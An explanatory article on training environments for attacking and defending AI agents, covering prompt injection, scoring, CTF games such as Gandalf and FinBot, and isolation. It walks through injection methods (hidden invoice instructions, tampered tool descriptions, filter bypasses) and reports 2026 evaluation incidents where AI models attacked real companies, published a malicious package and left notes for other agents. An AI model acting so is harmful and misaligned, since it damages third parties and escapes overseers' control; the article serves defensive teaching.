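# Simulated environments for practising attacks on and defences of AI systems, and how reliably they stay available

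## What is an exploit simulation environment for AI systems?

An exploit simulation environment is a deliberately vulnerable AI application in which people practise attacking a chatbot or similar program and then repairing it. It is closed off from real systems, so a successful attack harms nobody. Some environments are small puzzles in a browser window, and others imitate a whole company.

Take an invented example. A fictional wholesaler runs an assistant that answers suppliers' questions and handles their invoices. Its developers have told it, in writing, to approve invoices under 1,000 euros, to pass anything larger to a human manager, and never to reveal a certain discount code. The trainee plays a dishonest supplier. She wins the first half of the exercise if she gets the code out of the assistant, or if she gets it to approve an invoice for 9,000 euros. Then she changes sides. She receives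 the assistant's settings and source code, and has to make her own attack fail while honest suppliers still get their money. (The bank is part of the simulation too.)

The program she attacks, and later defends, is the *target*. It is built around a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces more text one *token* (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The model reads whatever the user types together with the *system prompt*, the developers' standing instructions. An LLM alone can only produce text. Developers turn it into an *agent* by connecting it to *tools*, which are functions in ordinary software that the model can call, such as looking up an order, sending an email or approving a payment. Without tools, the target could still leak the discount code, but it could not lose the 9,000 euros.

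### Why the target can't tell an order from a document

*Prompt injection* is input text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types that text into the chat. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot it has entered a debugging state and asks for its hidden rules. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in something the model will read later, without necessarily using the chat. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV that instructs the model to approve him. At the wholesaler, the obvious place to plant such text is an invoice.

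Web developers face a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

David C argues that an LLM has no place to apply such a fix. The model receives the system prompt, the supplier's message and the text of the invoice as one sequence of tokens, and it only predicts the next token. Nothing in that operation marks some tokens as instructions and others as data.

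Developers can still make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training a model to prioritise its instructions, marking outside text, or screening that text for injection attempts before the model reads it. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and other text on a technology that doesn't make one. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword an attack. He concludes that there is a "good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection. His forecast is based on how current models work, and a different kind of model could prove it wrong, but it seems the right assumption for anyone training defenders today.

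It also changes what counts as a repair. David C borrows an older term, the *confused deputy*, for a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing them. If the model is always confusable, a successful injection can do whatever damage an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and the most dependable protection is outside the model. At the wholesaler, the payment software could refuse any amount above 1,000 euros without a manager's approval. The model might still be tricked, but the software would block the payment. David C defines prompt injection by the developer's mistake of joining trusted instructions and untrusted content in one prompt, then relying on the answer as though the two were separate. A trainee who spends the second half of the exercise writing a stricter system prompt has probably missed that this mistake is better addressed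 outside the model.

### The ancestry in vulnerable web applications

Security teachers were building deliberately vulnerable software for practice long before LLMs. WebGoat, an early example that is still active, comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that works on software security. OWASP points out that few learners have an online bank or bookshop of their own to probe, and that they need somewhere safe and legal to practise. According to its training notes, learners show that they understand a flaw by exploiting a real instance of it, with hints and source code to help. WebGoat runs on the learner's own machine and by default accepts connections only from that machine. OWASP still tells users to disconnect from the internet while it runs, because the machine becomes "extremely vulnerable to attack", and warns them that trying the techniques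 elsewhere without authorisation will probably get them caught and fired.

Damn Vulnerable Web Application followed the same plan. The *Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA) Documentation* (2010) says it is for security professionals testing their skills and tools, web developers learning to secure their work, and teachers and their students. The application has several difficulty levels, and Kali Linux's *dvwa* page notes that its makers documented some vulnerabilities and left others for users to find.

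Juice Shop is an imitation online store whose copyright notice starts in 2014. According to OWASP, it contains many challenges of varying difficulty and a score board that tracks the player's progress, and finding the score board is one of the easy challenges. OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* presents FinBot, a practice platform built around AI agents, as the "Juice Shop for Agentic AI".

Environments with AI targets also use planted flaws, isolation and scoring, but the targets are less predictable. The same input usually exploits a flaw in web code every time, whereas an LLM's output normally involves some chance, so an attack that works once may fail on the next try.

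WebGoat, which OWASP's directory of vulnerable applications lists as "offline", fits entirely on one machine. An AI target also needs a model, and the most capable models mostly run on the servers of the companies that made them. An environment is *vendor-hosted* if it runs on a company's servers or calls a model that a company serves, since in either case the company can change or withdraw it. It is *self-hosted* if it runs on machines and models that the trainee or the training organisation controls. Full self-hosting therefore requires an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download, store and run without the developer's servers. If a trainee installs the wholesaler's whole application on her own laptop but still sends every message to a company's model over the internet, the environment is vendor-hosted, even if the installation instructions describe it differently.

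### Capture the flag

The other ancestor is the *capture the flag* (CTF) contest. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, defines it as an exercise in which participants raise their score by capturing "flags", usually random strings that the organisers have embedded in the challenges. The hacker convention DEF CON held the first widely known CTF in 1996. They have since become much more common, and ENISA (2021) drew its statistics from 879 public events.

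The two main formats are the *challenge format*, which most people in security call Jeopardy, and the *attack-defence exercise*. In the challenge format, organisers set separate problems, each worth points, and participants solve them in any order without attacking each other. In an attack-defence exercise, each participant or team receives a copy of the same vulnerable service and has to patch it and keep it running while stealing flags from everyone else's copy. *CTF for education* (January 2026) distinguishes attack-based, defence-based, Jeopardy and gamified or "wargame" contests, compares their learning objectives and accessibility, and recommends a mixture of all four.

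Both main formats work for AI targets with little change. The flag can be a string in the system prompt, like the wholesaler's discount code, or a forbidden action, such as the 9,000-euro approval. A forbidden action leaves no string to hand in, so the organisers need a *scorer*, a rule or program that decides whether the attempt succeeded. In an attack-defence version, each participant would guard her own copy of the assistant and write invoices to attack the others' copies.

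The formats test different things. In a report on CTF education, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL) compares a Jeopardy challenge to a written exam question, which the participant either solves or doesn't. This makes the challenge easy to run and mark, but a captured flag shows only that the trainee found one way in, not that she could close it or would notice someone else using it. An attack-defence exercise is closer to the defender's job, but it needs opponents who take part at the same time.

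### Benchmarks, scanners and cyber ranges

An exploit simulation environment is meant to improve a person's skills. People often confuse these training environments with several other kinds of software that combine AI, attacks and simulation, but those are meant to improve something other than the person using them, or to help people understand it better.

A *benchmark* tests models. Researchers run a fixed set of tasks or attacks against several models and compare the scores, and nobody has to learn anything through hands-on practice. Whether an environment is a benchmark depends more on how it is used than on its code. The wholesaler's assistant would become one if someone sent the same 200 prepared invoices to five different models and published how often each model paid.

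A *scanner* is a tool that sends automated probes or attacks to an application and reports what it finds. Makers of scanners use simulation environments to test them, because they need a vulnerable target. ZAP, a web scanner, publishes the results of runs against Juice Shop as a measure of its own performance, and its crawler found 91% of the expected addresses. For AI targets, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes something close to a scanner: scripts that carry out prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with a choice of model behind it. (MITRE is an American nonprofit research organisation, and ATLAS is its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.) Defenders can learn a good deal from watching such an attack, but they don't have to work out how to make it themselves.

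The confusion is worst with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for rehearsing attack and defence, when AI plays the attacker or the network defender. For example, CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, represents an office network as a set of connected machines, some with planted weaknesses. The attacking program starts in control of one machine and can attack locally, attack remotely or connect to another machine. It earns a reward for each machine it takes over, with larger rewards for more valuable machines, and learns over many games which moves earn rewards. A simple defending program detects infections with a preset probability and wipes the affected machines. Each weakness is represented only by a condition, a probability of success and an outcome, so no real exploit runs. Microsoft considered this abstraction a safeguard because nobody can use the trained attacker directly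 against a real network.

People can play CyberBattleSim too. In Microsoft's small example, the best strategy takes about 20 actions, and human players needed about 50 on average at their first attempt. Because the network never changed, a player who repeated the game could remember the winning sequence, which is a risk with any fixed training puzzle. But the simulation has no LLM, system prompt or text to inject, so someone who wants to defend the wholesaler's assistant can't practise for that problem there.

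### The lists behind the exercises, and the people who do them

Designers often label exercises with entries from public lists, so that an instructor can see which risks a course covers. The main list for agents is OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced in December 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). Its ten entries run from Agent Goal Hijack and Tool Misuse to Rogue Agents, and the wholesaler exercise would fall under the first two. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is organised by the attacker's goal, under sixteen headings such as Reconnaissance, Exfiltration and Impact. The stolen discount code belongs under Exfiltration and the bad payment under Impact.

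OWASP has a companion list for LLM applications in general, and OWASP (2026) cross-references its new edition to both ATLAS and the agentic list. Prompt injection ranks first for the third year running. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than a count of attacks, since there are still relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

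People use these environments for different reasons. Developers need to see code like their own fail and learn where a check would have stopped the attack. Some also need to correct a misconception, as David C finds that many people with web security experience assume prompt injection works like SQL injection and expect a similar fix. Security testers want a method for finding a weakness in a client's chatbot and demonstrating it convincingly before an attacker does. Their likely clients resemble the organisations that the Isle of Man centre lists as exposed, which range from firms that let staff question internal documents through an LLM to those whose assistants can access email, calendars and business systems.

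Incident responders care most about the traces an attack leaves. David C advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. He expects most attackers to refine an attack by trial and error, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first warning. Responders who have produced such a run themselves, by trying and failing to extract a discount code in a simulation, should find it easier to recognise.

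These environments appeal to students because, like WebGoat, they provide a target that is legal to attack. Students are also the group whose formal teaching is changing fastest. *Cybersecurity education in the AI era* (Geller, 2026) reports that colleges and universities are rushing to set up AI security programmes, though such courses remain less common than those in traditional cybersecurity or general AI.

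## How does such an environment run an attack and score it?

Suppose the trainee at the fictional wholesaler gives up on the discount code and tries to get a payment approved instead. She has a supplier account and an invoice for 9,000 euros, but the assistant needs a manager's approval for anything above 1,000 euros. Ordinary software handles most of the steps between her click on "submit" and the message that she has won, with a language model in the middle.

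FinBot, OWASP's practice platform, is a good published comparison because it also centres on suppliers and their invoices. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026) takes workshop participants through six exercises on the platform and explains how it scores each one.

### One round, part by part

The target is an agent. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the security company Lakera and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an agent as a loop. The software assembles a *context* containing the system prompt, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The model turns the context into an output. If the output contains a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until a stopping rule ends the loop. In this description the model keeps nothing between calls,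 so if an assistant appears to remember something, the software has put it back into the context.

Before the round, the organisers decide what the attacker must not obtain or change. This could be a planted secret, such as the discount code, but in this round it is the state of the ledger, a database table of payments. The ledger should never contain a payment above 1,000 euros without a manager's approval recorded next to it.

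The tools and data are simulated. The payment tool has the name and description of a real one, but it writes a row in the ledger instead of contacting a bank. Such a tool can return the same confirmation as a real one, so the model has little evidence that no money moved. The other suppliers and their account numbers are invented. FinBot simulates services for storing files, making payments, sending email, running system commands and calculating tax. It divides the work among six agents, including one that vets new suppliers and one that approves invoices.

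The attacker's text also has to reach the agent. FinBot's invoices have a free-text description field that the supplier fills in. The platform stores this text, the invoice agent later fetches it with a tool, and the software pastes it unfiltered into the agent's prompt, so the attacker never has to chat with the agent. Oakley and Modalavalasa call this the data channel in their slides and list tools as another channel. In one of their exercises, participants rewrite the email tool's description, which agents load while running and treat as trusted guidance.

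The round starts when the trainee uploads an invoice. Its final paragraph, in small type and addressed to the assistant, falsely claims that a manager has already approved the payment. The assistant calls the tool that opens the file, which adds the paragraph to the context alongside the system prompt. The model then calls the payment tool with the trainee's account number and the sum of 9,000 euros. The tool adds a row to the ledger and returns a confirmation, the model writes a message to the supplier, and the loop ends. The scorer then searches the ledger for a payment to the trainee's account that exceeds 1,000 euros and has no manager's approval. The 9,000-euro payment meets these conditions, so the trainee wins.

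*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course at Portland State University in which students carry out a similar attack. Their agent has one tool for searching documents and another for running commands on a Linux machine. A document about a Pokémon contains a command written in the format the agent uses for its next action. When a user asks about the Pokémon, the agent retrieves the document and runs the command.

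A log records the steps during the attack. FinBot can send out a record before and after each model call and tool call, including the tool's name and the details passed to it. The log is most useful when the trainee loses, because it can show whether the assistant never opened her attachment, opened it but ignored the paragraph, or called the payment tool and got an error. She needs a different next attempt in each case, and the defender would learn something different too.

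Finally, the environment resets by emptying the ledger, deleting the uploaded invoice and clearing the conversation. The model doesn't need to be reset, but the software's notes do. FinBot's agents write notes on suppliers that can enter later prompts, and one bonus exercise depends on planting text in these notes to reactivate a supplier the platform has rejected. Without a reset, a second attempt could succeed because of something left over from the first.

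### What counts as a win

The simplest scorer searches the assistant's reply for an exact piece of text, such as the discount code or the phrase "payment approved", and awards the point if it finds it. This takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and rejects a code that the model has made up. Tensor Trust, an online prompt-injection game, uses a strict version in which the model's reply must match one fixed phrase.

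But the scorer only compares characters, so it misses a code that the assistant spells backwards or splits across two replies, even though the trainee has obtained it. It can also count a refusal as a success if the assistant repeats the winning phrase, as in "I can't write 'payment approved' on this invoice". Organisers can get round the backwards spelling by asking the trainee to decode the code herself and type it into a box, as in an ordinary CTF. She can then also score with a friend's code, unless each trainee's copy of the environment has a different one.

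A state check scores an attack by what changed in the application rather than by what the assistant wrote. FinBot's second exercise awards points when the supplier has a low trust rating, the invoice exceeds 10,000 dollars, and the invoice's status is "approved". State checks seem the best choice for exercises about actions, because a payment appears in the ledger even if the assistant claims to have refused it.

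Checking the state doesn't show why it changed. If the assistant reads 90.00 euros as 9,000 on an innocent invoice, the trainee is credited with a success her attack didn't cause. Oakley and Modalavalasa partly deal with this by having participants first submit a large invoice with a plain description. The agent will probably reject it or hold it for review, and participants can compare that result with what happens to the manipulated version. A state check also covers only the facts its author thought of. If the wholesaler's scorer counts only single payments above 1,000 euros, a trainee who gets nine fake invoices of 999 euros paid scores nothing, even though she has taken 8,991 euros.

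People can also disagree about which state matters. Bazinska and colleagues define a vulnerability in the model as a case where an attacker with partial control of the context can manipulate the model's output or alter the agent's course. By that definition, the trainee has beaten the model as soon as it calls the payment tool for 9,000 euros, even if the payment software then refuses, whereas an exercise scored by the ledger would count the same attack as a failure. A defender who follows David C's advice and puts protection outside the model should expect these two scores to differ, and needs to know which one the exercise reports.

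FinBot's defence exercise has a gap of this kind. Participants connect a checking service that inspects each tool call and returns "allow" or "block", and they complete the exercise when it returns "block" for an invoice approval. According to the guide, the check is passive and the tool still runs, so the platform records a successful defence even though the invoice goes through. A service that blocked every approval, including legitimate ones, would also meet the listed conditions.

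Some attacks leave neither a fixed string nor a changed record to check for, so a second model often judges whether they succeeded. In FinBot's first exercise, participants try to make the invoice agent reveal its approval rules, which it could word in many ways. The judge reads only the agent's closing summary of its task and scores it from 0 to 100. Rules that leak into the agent's notes on the invoice therefore don't count, even though participants can read those notes. The scoring guide's top band, for a systematic disclosure of several rules, starts at 70, but the exercise registers a win only from 80, so a leak in the top band can still count as a failure.

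A judge can just as easily score a failed attack as a success. A model pressed to reveal its approval limits may invent some, and these look as systematic as real ones, so the judge needs the real rules for comparison. Bazinska and colleagues give the example of a judge that counts an attack as successful if a coding assistant added a malicious package to a program or planned to, even if the assistant would later have dropped the plan. The judge is also exposed to prompt injection, because it is a language model reading text that an attacker has influenced. The hardest level of Bazinska and colleagues' test uses a judge as a defence and runs it on the same model as the target, so a trick that works on one may well work on the other.

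Combining scorers helps, but less than one might expect. For the exercise with the rewritten email tool, FinBot checks that the participant has changed the tool's description and that sensitive supplier data has appeared in an outgoing message or web request. The guide's list of sensitive data includes email addresses. If these conditions are applied literally, any edit to the description followed by an ordinary message that mentions a supplier's email address would satisfy both.

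Other scoring results look odd because of what the exercises are meant to teach. FinBot halves the points in some exercises for blunt commands to ignore the rules, because participants are meant to practise persuasion. Its exercise on running malicious scripts teaches them to build trust gradually, so it counts a success only if the agent has already used a harmless system tool in the same conversation. A participant who gets the agent to run a malicious script with a single message therefore scores no points.

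A scorer that looks only at the outcome cannot check whether the trainee worked out the attack herself. NIST, the American standards institute, describes a similar problem in tests of models. Coding agents found information about a project's later state in its version history, and the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Trainees can similarly copy answers from walkthroughs. Executive Offense's newsletter *Labs2Learn* prints working attacks for three levels of one challenge in Agent Breaker, Lakera's game about attacking agents. A reader who pastes one in may get full marks without understanding it.

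### The same attack, tried again

She may also get a refusal. Executive Offense warns that text that scored 100 out of 100 for its author could score 60 or fail outright for a reader the next day, and suggests running it two or three more times before changing anything.

This happens because the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, after the hostile invoice, the next token starts an approval with probability 0.2 and a refusal with probability 0.8. The same invoice and system prompt will then produce an approval one time in five, on average.

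A setting called *temperature*, which Feng and Baker-Robinson introduce early in their course, changes these odds. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of approval stays at 0.2 when T = 1, falls to about 0.06 when T = 0.5, and rises to about 0.33 when T = 2. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so this attack would fail every time until the trainee changed a word and made approval the more likely token. The output of models on a company's servers can vary slightly even at zero. Replacing the model also changes the odds.

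Bazinska and colleagues allow for this by running each attack several times. In a simplified version of their notation, inserting an attack *a* into a context *C* produces a poisoned context *C*(*a*). The model *m* then produces the output *m*(*C*(*a*)), which a scoring function rates from 0 to 1. The average score over many runs estimates how well the attack usually works.

This randomness helps an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 20%, that probability is about 89% for ten attempts and above 95% for fourteen. An attacker who needs only one payment can keep submitting invoices if nobody notices the failed ones.

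A defender can mistake a few chance failures for a working fix. Suppose the trainee rewrites the system prompt, tries her old attack three times, and declares the vulnerability fixed when all three attempts fail. If the attack succeeded 20% of the time before the rewrite and the rewrite had no effect, she would still see three failures with probability 0.8^3, or about 51%.

Twenty failures in a row are better evidence, but the repaired target may still fail up to about 14% of the time. If the attack's true success rate is *p*, the probability of twenty straight failures is (1 − *p*)^20. This falls to 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result implausible, when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. At that rate, an attacker with ten more tries would get through with a probability of about 78%.

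| Independent attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still plausible (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

For anything beyond a few dozen attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

These figures assume a perfect scorer. If the scorer misses half of all real successes, the upper bound after twenty apparent failures doubles to about 28%. If it instead wrongly records a win in 2% of attempts, a trainee attacking a target she can't beat has about a 64% chance of at least one false win in fifty attempts. An exercise that allows unlimited attempts therefore needs a much more accurate scorer than one that allows three.

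The attempts must also be independent, but often they aren't. At a temperature of zero, twenty identical attempts provide little more information than one. People also learn from each refusal and change their wording, so the tenth attempt may have better odds than the first. The 14% applies only to one attack text, or one fixed way of choosing texts, against one target with one model, so a better-written invoice could succeed more often. A payment limit in ordinary software is easier to test because it doesn't depend on which token the model produces.

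### Keeping the attack inside the exercise

A successful attack on an agent can use whatever the agent can reach, so organisers have to decide in advance what that includes. The obvious precaution is to use fake data. FinBot's tax numbers and bank details are synthetic, and stolen data appears on a collection page inside the platform, so participants can complete a theft without harming anyone.

The tools should hold no live credentials, meaning passwords or keys that work on a real service. The wholesaler's payment and mail tools, for example, don't need a bank key or a real mailbox. A vendor-hosted target does need one working credential, the key used to call and pay for the model. The organisers should keep this key in the surrounding software, where the agent's tools can't reach it, and cap its spending.

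They should also block all outbound connections except those the exercise needs, such as the one to the model's server. In Feng and Baker-Robinson's example, the planted command fetched Portland State's home page. The demonstration was harmless and convincing, but a command line that can fetch one public page can probably fetch others. A dummy page inside the exercise would have shown the same thing.

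Each trainee should have a fresh instance of the assistant, with its own ledger, files and secret code. If trainees share one assistant, a hostile invoice from one of them can hijack it during another's round, and the scorer may credit the wrong person.

Between July and September 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had reached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. These evaluations tested models as attackers rather than training people, but they used simulated networks and CTF challenges much like those in training courses, so the mistakes made in isolating them are relevant.

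Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 reviewed runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, supplied the environments for these six runs. The models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

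Fictional details in the exercises added to the problem. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers chose a made-up company name that matched a real domain. According to Anthropic, its model had trouble reaching the simulated company in four runs and attacked the real one instead. In another exercise, a document told employees to install a software package that didn't exist. The model published a malicious package of that name on the real public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

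Other developers had used the same evaluator. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case, in which an accidental internet connection was combined with a fictional name that belonged to a real website. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists Meta among the companies affected. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Gemini guessed a password in one case and found login details in public records in the other two. The article adds that Irregular attributed the incident to the same problem.

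These accounts come from the companies involved, which have an interest in how the public sees the incidents, but they agree on the central failure: the network was open when it should have been closed. A sentence in a prompt doesn't close a network. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the runs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. For a training course, the equivalent check takes minutes. Before each session, someone tries to reach a public website from inside the target's machine and confirms that the attempt fails. (A closed network may not be enough for the most capable models. In the separate attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, the models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them.)

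Irregular now wants to recheck fictional names before every run, because people constantly register new domains. An easier option for course designers is to use addresses with reserved endings such as .example and .test. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards, set these endings aside in 1999 so that they would never belong to a real site. These addresses look less realistic, but that seems to matter little when the people using them know they are in an exercise.

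Relying on the logs to spot such accidents would be risky. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. It also says that ordinary monitoring tools flag the attacks that are meant to be part of the exercise. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 90% chance of finding no accidents.

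AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one evaluation. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. Some task prompts contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions, but it is adding checks that each task is solvable by the intended route. Course designers should do the same, because a trainee stuck on a broken task may also look for a way around it.

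One agent also left messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, with directions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI says its model reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. Resetting the test machines would not have removed any of this from GitHub's servers, so AISI had to work with GitHub to clean it up.

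## Which environments let people practise attacking AI systems?

The published targets range from chatbots, which can only talk, to groups of agents that read files, send email and move simulated money. Each added ability gives an attacker another way to compromise the target.

### Chatbots that keep a secret

Gandalf is a browser game in which a chatbot knows a password and the player tries to talk it into giving the password away. It grew out of an internal hackathon at Lakera, where one team built defences and another attacked them. Lakera opened the game to the public in May 2023 and has since changed owners. *You shall not pass* (Mathys, 2023) defines each level by three things: the system prompt, a guard that checks the player's message, and a guard that checks the model's reply.

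At level 1, the system prompt contains the password and no instruction to hide it. Level 2 adds an instruction never to reveal it, which stops direct requests but little else. Level 3 adds the first output guard, ordinary software that blocks any reply containing the password. Like the simplest scorers, it only compares characters, so an encoded password gets through. At level 4, a second language model checks the message and reply together for a leak. It catches many encodings, but it checks only one exchange at a time, so a player can collect the password in pieces.

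The next two levels check the player's input instead of the model's output. Level 5 blocks any message that contains the word "password" or "secret", so a player can get past it by writing in another language. At level 6, a language model decides whether the message asks about the password. Level 7 combines the guards from levels 3, 4 and 6. Mathys reports that only 8% of users reached level 7. There is also an eighth level, which Lakera keeps revising.

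A player's level is a poor measure of her skill, because the difficulty doesn't rise steadily. Mathys calls level 4 one of the hardest, and level 6 was surprisingly easy because its guard was too loose. The 8% is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't distinguish people who got stuck from people who got bored.

*Gandalf the Red* (2025), a research paper on the game, reports more than a million players and over 40 million prompts and password guesses. The players spent more than 25 years on the game in total, an average of roughly 13 minutes each. For most people, Gandalf is therefore a brief introduction to prompt injection, and a course built on it will need other exercises after the first hour.

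Gandalf also leaves out the best defence, which is to keep a secret out of the model's context so that no message can extract it. The game requires the password to be in the prompt. Players therefore see a series of guards around it, and may conclude that developers should protect a real secret with a better guard.

Lakera describes its game Gandalf as free and "ungated". *Hacking Gandalf*, a player's account from 23 June 2026, shows the game was still running then.

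CrowdStrike's *AI Unlocked* is a game similar to Gandalf. A chatbot called SAIGE guards a series of rooms, and the player escapes the first by getting five secret phrases out of it. Players score higher if they use fewer tokens, so a long cover story loses them points, whereas Gandalf lets them send any number of messages without penalty.

*Agent 0DIN* (Figueroa and Eddings, 2025) describes a game from Mozilla's 0DIN security team, with missions in which the player infiltrates an organisation and questions an AI character who works there. The player wins by extracting protected information in conversation. Figueroa and Eddings call these characters agents but mention no tools, so the game is closer to Gandalf than to one whose target has a payment function.

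The game's main addition is a role for the target. Each character has a job, a personality and a set of constraints, and it deflects questions, moralises and cites policy. The player has to work out what the character has been set up to do before misusing it, which is good practice for attacking a company's internal assistant. Figueroa and Eddings called the game experimental when they released it on 23 December 2025. The 0DIN team had built it in a short hackathon, and badges and new monthly challenges were planned but not yet available.

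### Ten applications in Agent Breaker

Gandalf: Agent Breaker replaces the single chatbot with ten invented applications. It launched on 20 August 2025, according to *Lakera Gandalf*, a beta tester's account. Players attack some of the applications through an ordinary chat box, trying to make a cycling coach reveal its system prompt, a shopping assistant list its tools, or a mental health chatbot swear.

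Other applications read something the player controls. Lakera's launch announcement for *Gandalf* describes a travel planner that takes tips from web pages and can end up recommending a phishing link. A code reviewer reads a rules file and can end up approving a backdoor. In another, the player writes the description of a weather tool and tries to use that description to leak the user's email address.

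Each application has five levels, and a score of 75 out of 100 unlocks the next. The early levels rely on the system prompt alone for defence, as Lakera's *Inside Agent Breaker* explains. At higher levels, a classifier compares the purpose of the player's message with a list of permitted purposes, or a language model judges whether the message contains malicious instructions. At the final level, every message must also get past Lakera Guard, a filter that Lakera sells.

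The scoring method depends on the objective. In ClauseAI, a legal assistant, the player plants a court filing meant to make the assistant email a protected witness's name to an outside address. The scorer first checks for the right tool call and details. It then measures how closely the output matches the expected one using ROUGE-L, a metric based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Finally, a classifier checks that the witness's name is included, and the scorer combines the three results.

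Partial credit helps learners by showing them that they are getting closer, which an all-or-nothing flag can't do. But when points depend on resemblance to an expected answer, a player might earn fewer points for getting the assistant to leak the name in an unexpected format, even though that leak would do just as much damage.

Each application captures a single moment in an agent's work, which Bazinska and colleagues call a *threat snapshot*. The exercise ends with the model's next output. Stopping there makes it practical to offer ten very different agents, and it isolates the model's part in the failure. But the player doesn't learn whether a payment limit or a second agent further along would have stopped the attack.

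In the closed beta, 947 users faced four levels per application, and the platform randomly assigned each of them one of seven models. Of 194,331 unique attacks, 10,935 scored above 75, or only about one in eighteen. Bazinska and colleagues then sent the successful attacks to all seven models. Even the 210 they selected as the strongest averaged only 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attack that works for a trainee on one model may not work on another.

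The public game also assigns models at random. Lakera's list includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Mixtral 8x7b, all of which are now old. Lakera found Mixtral easier to break than Claude 3.7, so it gives each model its own leaderboard in addition to the global one. If an instructor graded students on their raw scores, the grades would depend partly on which models the students were assigned.

Lakera's games are free to play, but the company collects the attacks that players write. It says it uses data from the games in its commercial filter and its testing service, and it invites companies to offer their unreleased applications as levels with prize money. This doesn't make the games less useful as practice, but trainees should keep real company information out of their prompts.

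### FinBot, a company run by agents

FinBot follows an attack through a whole business process, whereas Agent Breaker stops after one output. OWASP describes FinBot as a simulated vendor-management platform, the kind of system a company uses to take on suppliers, check their invoices and pay them. It has separate agents for vetting suppliers, approving invoices, fraud and compliance, payments, and communication. A sixth agent, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to the others and passes context between them.

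OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* describes the first version of FinBot, which focused on manipulating an agent's goals. The version that went live in April 2026 also covers tool misuse, data theft, running malicious code, and privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains powers their account shouldn't have.

Participants use five portals. They act as a supplier in the vendor portal and as company staff in the admin portal, so they can plant an attack as a supplier and then watch it take effect on an administrator's screen. In a third portal, the Dark Lab, they can tamper with the *tool servers*, the programs through which the agents reach files, email and payments. These servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The other two portals contain challenges and guided exercises.

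Hostile data can pass from a supplier to the company's administrators. In one version of the code-execution exercise, Oakley and Modalavalasa have participants upload a compliance document that contains hidden instructions. The instructions have no effect until an administrator has the document reviewed, which passes them to an agent that can run system commands. The supplier may have logged off by then, and a defender who monitors only the suppliers' chats would not see the attack take effect.

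It can also spread to other *tenants*, the suppliers who share the platform but should have no access to each other's data. OWASP says this can happen through context that the agents share. Oakley and Modalavalasa also demonstrate a simpler way for one supplier to harm another. The website shows each supplier only her own files, but the chat assistant calls the file-storage tool directly, and the tool doesn't check who owns a file. A supplier can therefore have the assistant delete a competitor's documents. This flaw is familiar from ordinary web applications, and adding an ownership check to the tool fixes it.

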